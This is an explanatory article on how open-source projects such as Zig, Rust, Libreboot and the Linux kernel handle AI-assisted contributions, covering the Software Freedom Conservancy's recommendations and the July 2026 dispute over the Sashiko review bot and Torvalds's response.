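Zig's developers call their reasoning "contributor poker". A reviewer who helps with a newcomer's patch is betting more on the person, who may stay for years, than on the patch. An LLM-written patch can therefore be a bad bet even if it is correct. In May, Pinchart preferred inexperienced human reviewers to a bot for a similar reason. Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, also thinks that automated submissions lower the quality of the code and weaken relations between the people working on it, according to InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026).

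The policy has a drawback. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and was probably the best-known software written in Zig. Bun's developers use AI heavily and kept their own fork of Zig, which compiled Bun four times faster. The fork, and Bun's later rewrite in Rust, led to another public argument about the ban. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) complained that the two sides had been too quick to treat each other as villains. He uses AI heavily and does not fully agree with Zig's approach, but he gave the money anyway.

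Rust, the language in which part of the kernel is written, has a looser rule, adopted by five of its teams for the main repository. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, announced it on August 5 and stressed that it was not an official position on LLMs. Jynn Nelson, who wrote it, had three complaints:

- A polished patch no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood the code.
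- Making code easier to write worsens the shortage of reviewers.
- People who paste a reviewer's questions into an LLM, and its answers back, waste the reviewer's time.

The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* requires contributors who want to use an LLM to first find a reviewer who volunteers to take the patch. They must then disclose the LLM's role and write the description and any comments themselves. Reviewers therefore handle LLM-written code only if they agree to. Patch authors did not have a similar choice with Sashiko.

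### A reversal at Libreboot

Libreboot replaces the built-in software that starts a computer. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the project banned all AI-generated code with version 26.11 and dropped the ban in November 2026. Its founder, Lhehaa Rhoeow, still did not like AI. But Libreboot builds on coreboot, which accepts AI-assisted code, and removing all of that code might have required large forks that Libreboot lacked the resources to maintain.

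The new policy only aims to reduce the amount of AI-generated code. Libreboot removed one feature after an AI-generated fix to it, so users now have to set battery charging limits by hand. But Rhoeow plans to accept code he suspects AI helped write, which might replace some of Intel's proprietary startup software. He would rather have free code written with some AI help than proprietary code written without it.

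Gentoo avoids this problem by restricting only what people contribute to Gentoo. It still distributes the Linux kernel, including the parts written with the help of an LLM. Any distribution that tried to exclude such code would face Libreboot's problem on a much larger scale.

Not every project is moving towards AI. In autumn 2026, nyalldawson proposed in *Add QEP428* that QGIS, a mapping program, change its AI policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

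### Projects that allow AI if a person answers for it

webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, lets contributors use whatever tools they like. Under webpack's *Ai Policy*, they must read and review all LLM-generated code or text before asking anyone else to do so, must be able to answer questions about it, and are fully accountable for it. The project encourages disclosure of significant AI help. Its developers call unreviewed LLM output an "extractive contribution", because it takes work from maintainers without the sender having done any.

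Fedora, a Linux distribution, also accepts AI-assisted work. Its council requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from a tool, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025).

webpack's rule also covers comments and feedback on other people's patches. Taken literally, it would stop a contributor from passing on an AI review without checking it, which is close to what Pinchart wanted in July. It does not deal with a bot that maintainers have installed themselves. Still, it shows that a project can accept AI-written code and object to unchecked AI reviews.

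The stricter projects also differ on this point. The developers of stb, a set of small C and C++ libraries, refuse even code that an AI has reviewed. Strudel, a program for making music with code, adopted a policy that leaves private use of LLMs alone. But one of its principles is that nobody working on the project should have to deal with LLM output there, as McLean (2026) explains in *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development*. Under that principle, Sashiko could not email its reviews to patch authors, though authors could run it themselves.

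### How the Conservancy wrote its recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US nonprofit that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences, published 14 recommendations on June 18, 2026, less than four weeks before Torvalds's email. It tried to make them useful to projects with very different rules.

The work had taken about four years, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026). Bradley Kühn, the SFC's policy fellow, published an essay on AI coding tools in 2022, and the SFC convened a committee of experts later that year. In 2024 it described an ideal AI coding system that would respect users' freedom. Some of its member projects then began regularly asking for moral and ethical guidance on existing systems.

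In November 2025, half of the SFC's staff and a group of volunteers formed a committee called "The LLM Elephant in the FOSS Room" (FOSS stands for free and open-source software). They had concluded that outright bans alone were no longer a good strategy. After more public discussions in early 2026, the committee drafted the recommendations. The document names two of the volunteers, John Sullivan and Stefano Zacchiroli; many others chose to stay anonymous.

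The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) describes its recommendations as "best practices (but not definitions or requirements)". The Conservancy expects to revise them, and projects are free to ignore them.

### The 14 recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* lists its recommendations in order of importance, and the first three are about how to treat people.

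The SFC's first recommendation is to "support, not just tolerate" those who reject LLM systems outright. Its second is that everyone should decide for themselves whether to use these systems, and nobody should have to use them under duress. The SFC is particularly concerned about employees whose managers order them to use AI, often under threat of dismissal, and it calls such orders "unconscionable".

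The third recommendation is that projects should not shun people who choose to use LLMs. A project with a total ban can still reject their patches, but it should treat them like any newcomer whose first patch is not good enough. It should thank them, explain gently why it will not accept the contribution, and welcome them to the community.

The next four recommendations concern the contribution itself. Contributors should spend "substantial time" reviewing LLM output before submitting it, and should understand it in depth. The SFC considers full disclosure "a moral imperative". It wants the name and version of the system and a short description of how it helped, in a form that software can read from the project's history. The kernel's Assisted-by line originally covered the name and version but not the description, while Bonzini's proposed tag for QEMU recorded what the AI was used for and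 omitted the model.

The SFC also says that people should send "unattended" contributions, which an LLM generated and nobody checked, only to an area that the project has explicitly set aside for them. Otherwise, people should assume such contributions are unwelcome. The SFC reasons that maintainers' time is precious and best spent dealing with other people. It also says contributors should archive their prompts and other records as if these were part of the source code.

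Three recommendations deal with licensing. The SFC advises against jumping to conclusions about whether LLMs let people strip the licence from someone else's code, because courts have not settled many of the legal questions. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require modified versions to stay under the same terms. The SFC says that if a developer gives an LLM a program under such a licence and asks for a patch, that licence applies to the patch. For new work, it recommends copyleft as the safest choice.

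The remaining four recommendations are about when to use LLMs at all. The SFC "detest[s]" proprietary tools but accepts them as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively accelerate improvements to free software. It points out that free-software developers have used proprietary tools for nearly 50 years. It asks people with the right skills to build LLM systems that are friendlier to free software, and advises everyone else to maintain their own skills and avoid using LLMs wastefully.

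### Whether the document is anti-LLM

Most of the SFC's advice is hard to reconcile with a later description of the document as very anti-LLM. The SFC backs projects that ban AI and wants people to resist proprietary systems, which include the most popular LLM tools. But it also tells projects to welcome people who use these tools, and tells developers to feel comfortable using them when the benefit is large enough. It strongly opposes proprietary software and forced use of AI, but its objections to LLMs in themselves are more limited.

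The document covers systems such as Claude Code that help people write contributions, and a footnote warns that it may not apply to other uses of LLMs. It does not directly discuss review bots, but both sides of the kernel dispute could find support in it.

Pinchart's side could cite the SFC's preference for human contact and its warning about unattended output, because nobody checks Sashiko's emails before they are sent. The principle of self-determination might also support authors who do not want to deal with an LLM, though the SFC wrote it about having to use one. Gushchin's side could answer that a mailing list whose maintainers have opted in is the kind of designated area the SFC meant. They could also defend Gemini as a strategic compromise, since it finds bugs in free software that people have missed. These arguments are all by analogy, and the SFC's recommendations do not settle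 them.

### Critics who found it too lenient

Most people who replied to the Software Freedom Conservancy on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites, wanted a firmer stand against AI. Several accused it of treating both sides as equally reasonable. The replies are a poor sample of free-software developers, since people who were satisfied had less reason to write. But they show that many of the people most opposed to LLMs did not think the document supported their position.

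The line about not shunning AI users caused the most anger. The commenter onepict argued that communities have freedom of association, and that a project which has clearly refused LLM contributions may turn the contributor away. Kühn answered that the recommendations allow this and only ask projects to do it nicely. The committee had argued for days over how to make clear that an automatic form letter was acceptable.

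That answer removes much of the disagreement about patches, but people still disagree about how to treat those who use AI. Under a second Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) post, some commenters wanted to avoid AI users altogether or share lists of them, which the SFC plainly opposes. Other commenters read the line more generously, as a request not to bully anyone.

Kühn compared shunning LLM users to how free-software activists once treated users of Apple and Microsoft products. Critics replied that a laptop mainly affects its owner, while LLM output goes into code that other people have to maintain. This is a good objection to LLM use in contributions but a weaker one to private use, which one otherwise hostile commenter would accept from people who carefully disclosed anything that might affect a project.

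In the argument about strategic compromise, a commenter called jens wrote that generative AI is meant to take the means of production from developers and give it to the owners of the models. Kühn replied that copyright and proprietary software had the same purpose, and that activists had turned copyright against its owners by inventing copyleft.

The comparison is inexact because programmers normally own the copyright in what they write in their own time and can use it to impose the GPL, while paying for a proprietary model gives them no such control over the model. Kühn's other example works better. He wrote that the free compiler GCC and the text editor Emacs would not exist if their creator had boycotted everything proprietary. But free-software developers eventually replaced many of the proprietary tools they had started with. The compromise therefore depends heavily on the SFC's call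 for better LLM systems, and a model costs far more to build than a compiler did.

Another commenter saw a conflict within the document itself, asking how the SFC could call the use of these tools appropriate while the copyright questions were still open. Kühn told a different critic that he had a year of notes on the legal questions and that the SFC had to publish in stages. Developers therefore had to decide about the tools before they had the advice they most needed. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU, which would confine AI to code that is easy to remove, was a more practical response to the same uncertainty.

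People also objected to the statement that many of the ethical issues are "not currently fully understood". They listed energy use, badly paid work on training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Kühn could not imagine that anyone fully understood something so complex after only four years. The SFC had focused mainly on software freedom and deferred to other experts on the environment. That is reasonable given its expertise, but it does not answer someone who rejects LLMs for environmental reasons. One commenter called self-determination an illusion, arguing that each person's use makes LLMs seem more normal to everyone else.

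Despite the call for disclosure, people may hide their use of AI if admitting it could get a patch rejected. NeilBrown saw the same weakness in the kernel's 2025 draft. When asked how anyone could be certain that a developer had used AI, Kühn said the committee had discussed this at length and that he wanted to look into ways of detecting slop.

A few people defended the document. One thought it got most things right. Another wrote a long critique but was glad that a respected organisation gave first place to support for people who refuse AI. Zacchiroli, who had helped draft it as a volunteer, said the free-software movement needed the guidance and asked critics to judge it by its contents rather than by the names attached.

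## The July 2026 exchange and what Torvalds wrote

Laurent Pinchart cited the Conservancy's recommendations in a linux-media mailing list thread within four weeks of their publication. He wanted maintainers to check Sashiko's findings before passing them to patch authors. Roman Gushchin objected. In his reply to Gushchin, Torvalds ruled that the kernel project does not oppose AI, but he did not say who should check the findings.

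### The thread on linux-media

*Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* reports that developers on the list were discussing whether to connect Sashiko to Patchwork, the media maintainers' patch tracker. Patchwork already shows the results of automatic checks beside each patch, so a connection could have put Sashiko's findings on a page maintainers already read, without necessarily sending anything to patch authors. But Sashiko can also email its reviews, and Pinchart was concerned about what authors would receive.

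He asked that nobody forward Sashiko's comments to an author until a person had checked them. Maintainers who wanted the reviews would confirm that the problems were real and choose which comments to send. Otherwise, he argued, authors would have to sort out the false positives. Reading a review may take an author an hour even if acting on it is optional, so this request went further than his position in May, when he had opposed making authors act on automated reviews but accepted that maintainers could use them.

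Other developers had already raised the question. *The role of LLMs in patch review*, LWN's article on Andrew Morton's attempt to make authors respond to Sashiko, described the argument as potentially relevant to many other parts of the kernel. On July 1, developers on linux-mtd, the list for flash memory and similar storage, were deciding how to set up Sashiko's emails. One wanted it to reply to everyone in a patch's thread. Michael Walle (2026), in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, preferred that it reply "only to us", meaning the maintainers, who would review the comments and then forward or link to them. He was afraid that submitters would otherwise reply to "useless/wrong suggestions", though he was also open to sending the reviews to everyone.

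This was nearly the same rule as Pinchart's, with a purely practical reason behind it. Pinchart, however, also appealed to the Conservancy's recommendations.

Gushchin replied that compulsory checking would make "the point of sashiko - helping maintainers - unachievable". If the real aim was to avoid LLMs altogether, he wanted the developers to discuss that, "not how to make each use case more complex". He thought the Conservancy's document expressed "a very anti-LLM position in general", and suggested deciding separately whether Linux shared it.

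"Unachievable" was probably too strong. A maintainer who checks ten comments and confirms eight real bugs has spent time, but may have learned of several that a human reviewer would have missed. Checking a report of a missing lock is usually quicker than finding the missing lock unaided. But Gushchin was right that the rule would give more work to the people Sashiko was supposed to relieve, and the busiest maintainers might stop forwarding its reviews.

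Torvalds sent his answer to the linux-media mailing list at 20:06 Pacific time on Tuesday, July 14, 2026. That was 03:06 UTC on July 15, so some reports give the later date. Willison (2026) also identifies the list as the source of the passage on forking the kernel.

The email quotes Gushchin's description of the Software Freedom Conservancy's document as very anti-LLM, and Torvalds's reply begins "Yes." He then wrote "And no, that's not the position of the Linux kernel." He therefore agreed with the description but rejected the document as a guide for the project. The description is doubtful, since the document also asks projects not to shun people who use LLMs. Its tone may have encouraged that reading, as its opening sentence refers to the "growing conundrum" of generative AI.

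### The claims in the email

Torvalds replied in fewer than 400 words and did not mention Sashiko, Patchwork or Pinchart by name. He began by invoking his authority, writing that he knew some people "really dislike AI" but was willing to "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer". He usually lets maintainers decide how to run their subsystems, but here he was ruling for the whole project.

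People who have a problem with that, Torvalds wrote, can "do the open-source thing and fork it", or "just walk away". The developers of a fork that excluded AI-assisted code would have to do without many later fixes from the mainline or write their own. Neither option suits someone who only wants to stop getting unchecked AI comments, because that requires the maintainers of one mailing list to change a setting.

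Torvalds calls AI "a tool, just like other tools we use", and "clearly a useful one", though he says its usefulness may not have been so clear a year earlier. In the summer of 2025, Sasha Levin still considered LLMs too expensive for checking patches before merging. A year later, Sashiko had found many bugs that human reviewers had missed. Even Lorenzo Stoakes, who objected to how Morton wanted to use it, had fixed bugs in his own patches because of its reviews.

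Torvalds's claim that AI is useful has good support, at least for review. He goes too far when he adds that anyone who doubts it "clearly hasn't actually used it". Krzysztof Kozlowski had received enough of Sashiko's reviews to lower his opinion of their value. Pinchart's request did not depend on Sashiko being useless, since asking maintainers to pick out the good comments only makes sense if there are some.

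Torvalds lists the economics of AI among the questions that remain open ("what the economy of it will actually look like in the end") but doesn't elaborate. For the kernel, the immediate issue is who would pay for Sashiko's reviews if Google stopped. He had dismissed that kind of worry at the December 2025 summit, so calling the question open was a small concession, though he didn't connect it with Sashiko.

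Torvalds calls AI "somewhat painful" because it adds to maintainers' workloads and because "it keeps finding embarrassing bugs". Finding a bug that was already in the kernel is useful, even if it embarrasses the person who wrote it, but a false report has no such benefit. Torvalds mentions both kinds of pain in one sentence, whereas Pinchart was complaining only about false reports.

**The tools must help maintainers.** Torvalds ridicules people who put their heads in the sand and sing "La La La". He writes that the solution is to make sure LLM tools "help maintainers instead of just causing them pain". This is the closest he comes to a standard for deciding how to use Sashiko. The Russian-language report adds that the tools should not clutter the mailing lists with useless messages. The email does not include this condition, which would have given Pinchart some support.

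Torvalds mentions maintainers in his standard but does not mention patch authors there or anywhere else in the email. The standard also resembles Gushchin's phrase about helping maintainers, so Torvalds may have meant to take his side. But an unfiltered review can also take up a maintainer's time. If an author rewrites correct code to satisfy a false comment, the maintainer has to review the new version and explain why the old one was better. Walle feared something close to this.

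"We're not forcing anybody to use it," Torvalds writes. Nobody has to run an LLM, and maintainers choose whether to turn on Sashiko's emails, which Tom's Hardware describes as opt-in for each mailing list. The claim is less clearly true of patch authors, who cannot decline the reviews once a list has opted in. If the maintainer then waits for answers before merging, the author has to deal with an LLM's output to get the patch into the kernel. Whether this counts as being forced to "use" AI depends on the meaning of "use", which Torvalds does not define.

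Torvalds promises to "very loudly ignore" people who "argue against other people from using it". The Russian-language report translates this as people who try to forbid others from using AI, which is narrower, because someone can argue against a tool without trying to ban it. Pinchart was not clearly doing either, since his proposal would let maintainers keep using Sashiko on every patch if they checked its findings before sending them on. Gushchin would answer that a condition works like a ban if it is burdensome enough.

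**People make mistakes as well.** Torvalds admits that AI isn't perfect, but he tells its critics to look at themselves, since "natural intelligence" is not "always all that great either". This is a fair answer to people who would reject a tool because it is sometimes wrong. Kernel developers do not expect perfection from human reviewers, three of whom missed the bug in Jens Axboe's five-line test patch.

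But a maintainer can't tell from the comparison what to do with a particular review. The kernel's procedures exist because people make mistakes. Authors write bugs, so reviewers check the code and maintainers check the reviewers. If AI is fallible in the same way, that seems to be a reason to check its comments too, and the dispute was over who should do it.

Torvalds ends the email by saying that the social side of open source is important and often motivates people, but is "a side benefit, not the point of the project". He says that Linux is not a "social warrior" project and that its developers work in the open because this produces better technology, "not because of religious reasons". They make decisions "primarily based on technical merit", he writes, not out of fear of new tools.

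This is his answer to the Conservancy, which had based much of its advice on software freedom and on how people should treat each other. The free-software developer DeVault later objected in *AI in Linux* that the kernel's choice of licence was itself a political act. For the July thread, the more practical weakness is that wasted time is a technical problem for a project short of reviewers, so a maintainer could accept everything Torvalds wrote about technical merit and still prefer Pinchart's rule. The word "primarily" also leaves some room for other considerations.

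### What Torvalds decided and what he left open

Torvalds decided that the kernel project has no general policy against AI. He referred to "AI" and "LLM tools" in general, not just to their use in review, so the decision also covers people who use LLMs to search for bugs or write patches. It left the existing rules on human review, sign-offs and disclosure in place.

He also decided that no one may stop another developer from using these tools because of a general dislike of AI. For instance, Pinchart could not have used the Conservancy's recommendations to stop the networking maintainers from running LLMs on the patches they receive.

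The email does not address who checks an AI finding, whether the author must answer it, whether minor findings need the same treatment as serious ones, or whether an author may ask not to receive the reviews. On these matters, each subsystem's maintainers continued to choose their own email policy, the arrangement Gushchin had explained in May. The media maintainers could therefore have adopted Pinchart's rule for their own list on July 15, or made every author answer every comment, without contradicting anything Torvalds had written the night before.

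### A hypothetical review with ten comments

Suppose Sashiko makes ten comments on a patch and two are false. That is a false positive rate of 20 percent, the top of the range Sashiko's developers estimate, as reported in Ars Technica's *Linus Torvalds to critics of AI coding in Linux* (2026).

Even a completely wrong report takes time to handle. pm215 (2026) listed the steps in *Everyone insane or what?*, a reader's comment on LWN: go through the report, work out what it is suggesting, determine that it is wrong, and dismiss it. The reader added that the effort is the same however sophisticated the tool is.

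The times below are made up:

- Anyone who checks a comment needs 6 minutes to decide whether it is correct.
- An author needs another 5 minutes to explain on the list why a comment is false, and the maintainer needs 2 minutes to read the explanation.
- If a maintainer has already confirmed a comment, the author needs only 3 minutes to understand it.
- Fixing the eight real bugs takes equally long under every rule, so the example leaves it out.

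| Rule | Author's time | Maintainer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko emails the author, who must fix or answer every comment | 70 minutes | 4 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Sashiko emails the author, who may leave comments unanswered | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 72 minutes |
| The maintainer checks all ten comments and forwards the eight correct ones | 24 minutes | 60 minutes | 84 minutes |

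Under the first rule, the author spends 60 minutes checking ten comments and 10 minutes answering the two false ones. Under the second, the author reads all ten comments but answers none, and the maintainer spends 12 minutes finding out why two of them led to no change. Compared with the first rule, Pinchart's rule saves the author 46 minutes but adds 56 minutes to the maintainer's work.

The totals are close, but the rules divide the work very differently between maintainers and authors. A maintainer who handles 20 such patches a week would spend 80 minutes on AI comments under the first rule and 20 hours under Pinchart's. If each patch comes from a different author, no author spends more than 70 minutes under any rule. This difference is the strongest argument for Gushchin's position, because the kernel has thousands of authors and far fewer maintainers, so an hour of a maintainer's time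 is usually harder to replace.

The example overstates the extra work created by Pinchart's rule by counting all 60 minutes. A maintainer who was going to review the patch would do some of that reading even without the rule.

The result also changes with the number of false comments. If five of the ten are false, which is about what Stoakes estimated in March, the first rule takes 95 minutes and Pinchart's takes 75. With these invented times, the two rules take equally long when three comments in ten are false, and above that, having the maintainer check first saves time overall. Kozlowski and Guenter Roeck gave almost opposite estimates of Sashiko's accuracy in May, so the same calculation could have led them to different conclusions.

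The contributor's experience also matters. A newcomer who needs 15 minutes to judge each comment would spend 160 minutes under the first rule, and might change the two things that were not broken. An experienced driver author may know the code better than the subsystem maintainer, and could perhaps dismiss a false comment in a minute. A maintainer might therefore sensibly filter reviews for new contributors and send unfiltered reviews to everyone else, but would have to decide who counts as new.

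Ts'o and the other ext4 developers had chosen their rule by first trying the reviews on a small group. A similar trial would let a subsystem replace the invented figures with real ones. The subsystem would still have to decide how to value an author's hour against a maintainer's, which is partly a judgement about fairness.

### From checking comments to opposing LLMs

Pinchart asked for a procedure, and by the end of the exchange Torvalds was ruling on whether Linux is an anti-AI project. Gushchin had connected the two questions, with some reason. Pinchart had cited an outside organisation's recommendations to support his request, and if the project was going to follow them on review comments, it was reasonable to ask whether it accepted them in general. Pinchart had also already raised the ethical side of the argument in May, when he wrote that using AI tools was a personal ethical decision.

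Gushchin also seems to have worried that developers who dislike LLMs but cannot get a ban might keep asking for small restrictions, such as manual checks and extra approvals, until nobody bothers with the tools. That would be a good reason to settle the general question first, so that the same disagreement does not keep returning in different forms.

Pinchart's request still does not depend on opposing LLMs. Walle had suggested much the same thing two weeks earlier because he did not want submitters to waste time on wrong comments. Stoakes and the webpack developers likewise accepted AI tools but wanted a person to check the output before others had to deal with it. Pinchart could have made the same request, and cited authors' time as the reason, even if the Conservancy had never published its recommendations.

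Even knowing that Linux is not an anti-AI project, a media maintainer still has to decide whether to forward ten comments or eight. Torvalds's answer may have made that decision harder to discuss, because a developer who complains about false positives now risks looking like someone who wants AI out of the kernel. He did not say that such complaints were unwelcome, and his standard that the tools should help maintainers gives them a reason to report when the tools don't. But he wrote much more forcefully about people who reject AI than about how to make it less painful.

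The Patchwork proposal might have offered a compromise. If Patchwork had displayed Sashiko's findings and the bot had sent no email, maintainers could have read the findings without having to confirm each one, and authors could have chosen whether to read them. That would have met Pinchart's objection only if maintainers did not then tell authors to deal with every finding.

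## How developers, free-software advocates and the press responded

Pinchart kept objecting on linux-media after Torvalds's email, and Torvalds replied with a blunter message. This second message got much less attention because the press reports published around July 16 quoted the first. Several reports also described the dispute as being about AI-written code, when it was about AI review.

### The rest of the thread

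According to a comment on Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux*, Pinchart continued to object to AI after the July 14 email, and Torvalds explained why he found the tools useful. When Pinchart still disagreed, Torvalds wrote, "So this is where the discussion ends." The commenter described Pinchart as insisting that AI is bad, which may be unfair to him, since the commenter seems to have sided with Torvalds. Another reader recalled that Pinchart had raised the ethics of using LLMs and that Torvalds had brought up veganism as a comparison.

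In the closing message, Torvalds told Pinchart, "If you don't have technical reasons, you don't have reasons." He called avoiding AI a "PERSONAL choice" that Pinchart should not expect to affect anybody else. He also connected the dispute to an old division among programmers. Supporters of "free software" usually treat the freedom to study and change a program as an ethical question, while many people who prefer the term "open source" care more about the quality of the result. Torvalds wrote that this was why Linux is not GNU/Linux, the name the Free Software Foundation prefers. He added, "So keep your ethics where they belong - in your personal life."

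In his first email, Torvalds wrote that the project decides "primarily" on technical merit. His closing message took a harder line and allowed no other basis for decisions. Another Slashdot commenter doubted that the kernel project decides only on technical merit, and pointed to patches that had replaced words such as "blacklist" for non-technical reasons.

Pinchart had originally asked that maintainers "triage and verify" Sashiko's reviews "before bothering authors". Even under Torvalds's rule, he could have defended that request by counting the hours lost to false positives.

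Ted Ts'o said in the thread that LLMs have several uses and that lumping them together does not help. Steven Rostedt wrote to the list on July 15, and one forum reader cited his message as showing that the argument was about a reviewing tool.

Giacomo Tesio's message of July 16 was much more hostile to Torvalds. He argued that Google, Meta, Microsoft and other members of the Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds, had trillions of dollars at stake in AI. Developers did not have to favour AI, he wrote, but anyone who didn't would be "countered or silenced" wherever technical decisions were made. He concluded that no ethical or technical argument would count if it might annoy Torvalds's employers.

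The Software Freedom Conservancy appears not to have replied in public. The press reports on the email include no response from the organisation or from Bradley Kühn, who had responded in June to complaints that the same recommendations were too friendly to AI.

### How the press described the dispute

Torvalds wrote about AI in general and never mentioned code review, so anyone who read only his own sentences could easily mistake the thread's topic. Sashiko's name appeared only in a passage he quoted from Gushchin and in the subject line, "Linking Patchwork with Sashiko?", which Yσɠƚԋσʂ reproduced in *Linus*, a post on the forum network Lemmy. Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds* printed what it called the full transcript but began at "Yes.", omitting the passage Torvalds was agreeing with. It did say that the topic was AI review of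 kernel changes.

Tom's Hardware gave the fullest account and put code review in its headline. It correctly reported that Pinchart wanted someone to sort Sashiko's comments before patch authors received them. But it mistakenly said Gushchin had called Pinchart's position anti-LLM, when he was describing the Conservancy's document. A Lemmy commenter made the same mistake and found it absurd that anyone would call Pinchart's request "a very anti-LLM position".

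Ars Technica addressed its headline to "critics of AI coding in Linux", although the article described Sashiko as a review system. It reported that Torvalds rejected people who demand that projects accept no LLM-generated code. This follows from his ruling, which covered every use of AI, but his email did not mention generated code. The article also described the question as whether maintainers should face a flood of automated emails, but Pinchart was worried about authors and wanted maintainers to do more of the checking.

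Ars Technica also cited a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which open-source programmers were 19 percent less productive with AI tools but believed they were 20 percent more productive. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR thought it likely that the tools now helped more. A Lemmy commenter complained that the article left out METR's warning that its new data were "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The omission matters when judging Torvalds's claim that AI is useful, but METR measured people working on their own programming tasks, so its results have little bearing on who should check a comment from Sashiko.

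Two other outlets identified Sashiko as a review system, but each confused another point. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork off* attributed the email to "criticism from developer Roman Gushchin" and did not mention Pinchart, so readers could not tell whom Gushchin was answering. PC Gamer's *'It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either'* invited unhappy readers to fork their favourite distribution. A distribution combines the kernel with other software, so a fork of Debian, for example, would still contain the same kernel unless its developers forked that too.

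TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* described a discussion about "anti-LLM feelings" and did not mention Sashiko or code review. It also said that AI-generated fixes had often bloated the kernel without addressing the underlying problem. In May, Torvalds had made the milder complaint that trivial fixes were arriving too late in the release cycle.

Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue* (2026) opened with worries about low-quality submissions, the origin of AI-written code, and whether developers can legally certify it. Kernel developers had argued about all of these in 2025, but the certification worry doesn't apply to AI code review, since review comments don't have to be certified. In his July 23 essay, DeVault discussed AI-written code, counting just over 1,200 kernel commits with an Assisted-by tag,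 separately from the AI review tool Sashiko.

HotHardware's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs* correctly explained that Gushchin was describing the Conservancy's recommendations. It then blamed the dispute on a small, noisy group of political activists and an "extremely American culture war", but gave no evidence about the people in the thread. Michael Walle had suggested much the same procedure as Pinchart for purely practical reasons.

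### Complaints about the headlines

Some readers thought the headlines made the email sound more hostile than it was. One Lemmy commenter called the Ars Technica headline "a hell of a cherry pick" from an email with a very specific context. Others who had read the email disagreed, and one thought the article represented Torvalds's opinions accurately. The Lemmy user banause blamed the outrage on people who read only headlines. The blogger Christian Cleberg called the backlash predictable and the real debate "far more nuanced".

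The complaint is fair when applied to "fork off" and HotHardware's "Go Fork Yourself", which were the outlets' own jokes. But Torvalds did write "fork it" and "just walk away", and he later told Pinchart to keep his ethics to himself. The headlines were more misleading about the subject of the dispute than about his tone.

Some of the articles with harsher headlines were fairly mild. HotHardware said the email "isn't exactly pro-AI", because Torvalds didn't require anyone to use the tools and admitted that they caused problems. Windows Central also thought he was being pragmatic rather than advocating AI.

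Short quotations made Torvalds sound more enthusiastic about AI. Willison and Daring Fireball's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) both reproduced the opening of the email without comment. They stopped before the sentence in which he calls AI somewhat painful, and they left out his demand that the tools help maintainers. At a conference in Mumbai earlier in July, Torvalds had said that it could take hours to tell an invented bug report from a real one, according to It's FOSS.

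### Agreement on practical grounds

Forum comments illustrate the arguments people made. They do not show how common each opinion was, because people choose whether to comment and each site attracts a different crowd.

Many who agreed with Torvalds cared mainly about results. One Slashdot commenter said the only question was whether a reported bug was real. If it was, somebody should fix it, and if not, the report had already wasted too much time. Another summed up Torvalds's attitude as "Trust, but verify".

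Others argued that the kernel project could not safely refuse LLMs, because attackers will use them to look for security holes whatever the project decides, and developers had better find the holes first. This is a strong argument against banning AI searches for bugs, in new patches as well as old code. It would not have settled the July dispute, because Pinchart had not asked for a ban.

The user Yσɠƚԋσʂ agreed with Torvalds but thought there was a big gap between tools that help the person using them and the story that AI companies tell executives about replacing workers. In another discussion, a commenter called LLMs "damage control for poor engineering decisions" and would rather have seen the project move from C to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Yσɠƚԋσʂ replied that Rust would not catch mistakes in logic, such as incompatible assumptions between two subsystems, and that nobody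 was going to rewrite millions of lines of C.

The user banause compared the kernel to a child cycling among cars, with the cars standing for AI. Banause argued that society should make the roads safer, but that in the meantime a responsible parent makes the child wear a helmet. In this analogy, Torvalds was the parent and rules for using AI were the helmet. ZILtoid1991 rejected this, arguing that societies consist of individuals and that a project as prominent as Linux makes AI more respectable by accepting it. They disagreed about whether Torvalds was adapting to something he could not stop or helping to spread it, though he could plausibly have been doing both.

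### AI for review but not for writing code

Some people wanted LLMs to review code but not write it. A Tom's Hardware reader accepted AI for reviewing and error checking as long as nobody trusted it blindly. Another thought it would be safe to use a model made specifically to check the kernel if it couldn't correct the code automatically. A Slashdot commenter wanted AI to check and test the code and then "let me decide what to do", because a generated snippet might work well but be hard to understand and maintain.

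Sashiko, which only comments on patches, already fits that description fairly well. These readers agreed with Pinchart that a person must check the output, but did not say whether the author or the maintainer should do it.

Another Slashdot commenter doubted that writing code and reviewing it would stay separate. If every reviewer relies on the same popular LLM, several human approvals may mean only that the model approved code it had generated. The commenter had seen this happen at a company. The kernel has some protection because Gushchin agreed in May to stop Sashiko from giving Reviewed-by tags. But a person can still add the tag after reading only an AI review, with the same result, and nobody could tell from the tag.

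### Worry that careless users would take the email as permission

One forum commenter agreed with Torvalds's email but feared that vibe coders would "take that and run with it because the Linux Jesus said so". Another replied that such people already felt justified and that the email would not change much.

Lorenzo Stoakes had warned in January that press coverage of the kernel's AI rules would attract more AI patches. Headlines about "AI coding" made that a little more likely in July. Someone who read only the Slashdot summary would have learned that the kernel "will not ban AI-assisted coding tools" but might have missed that the submitter must review all the code and take full responsibility for it.

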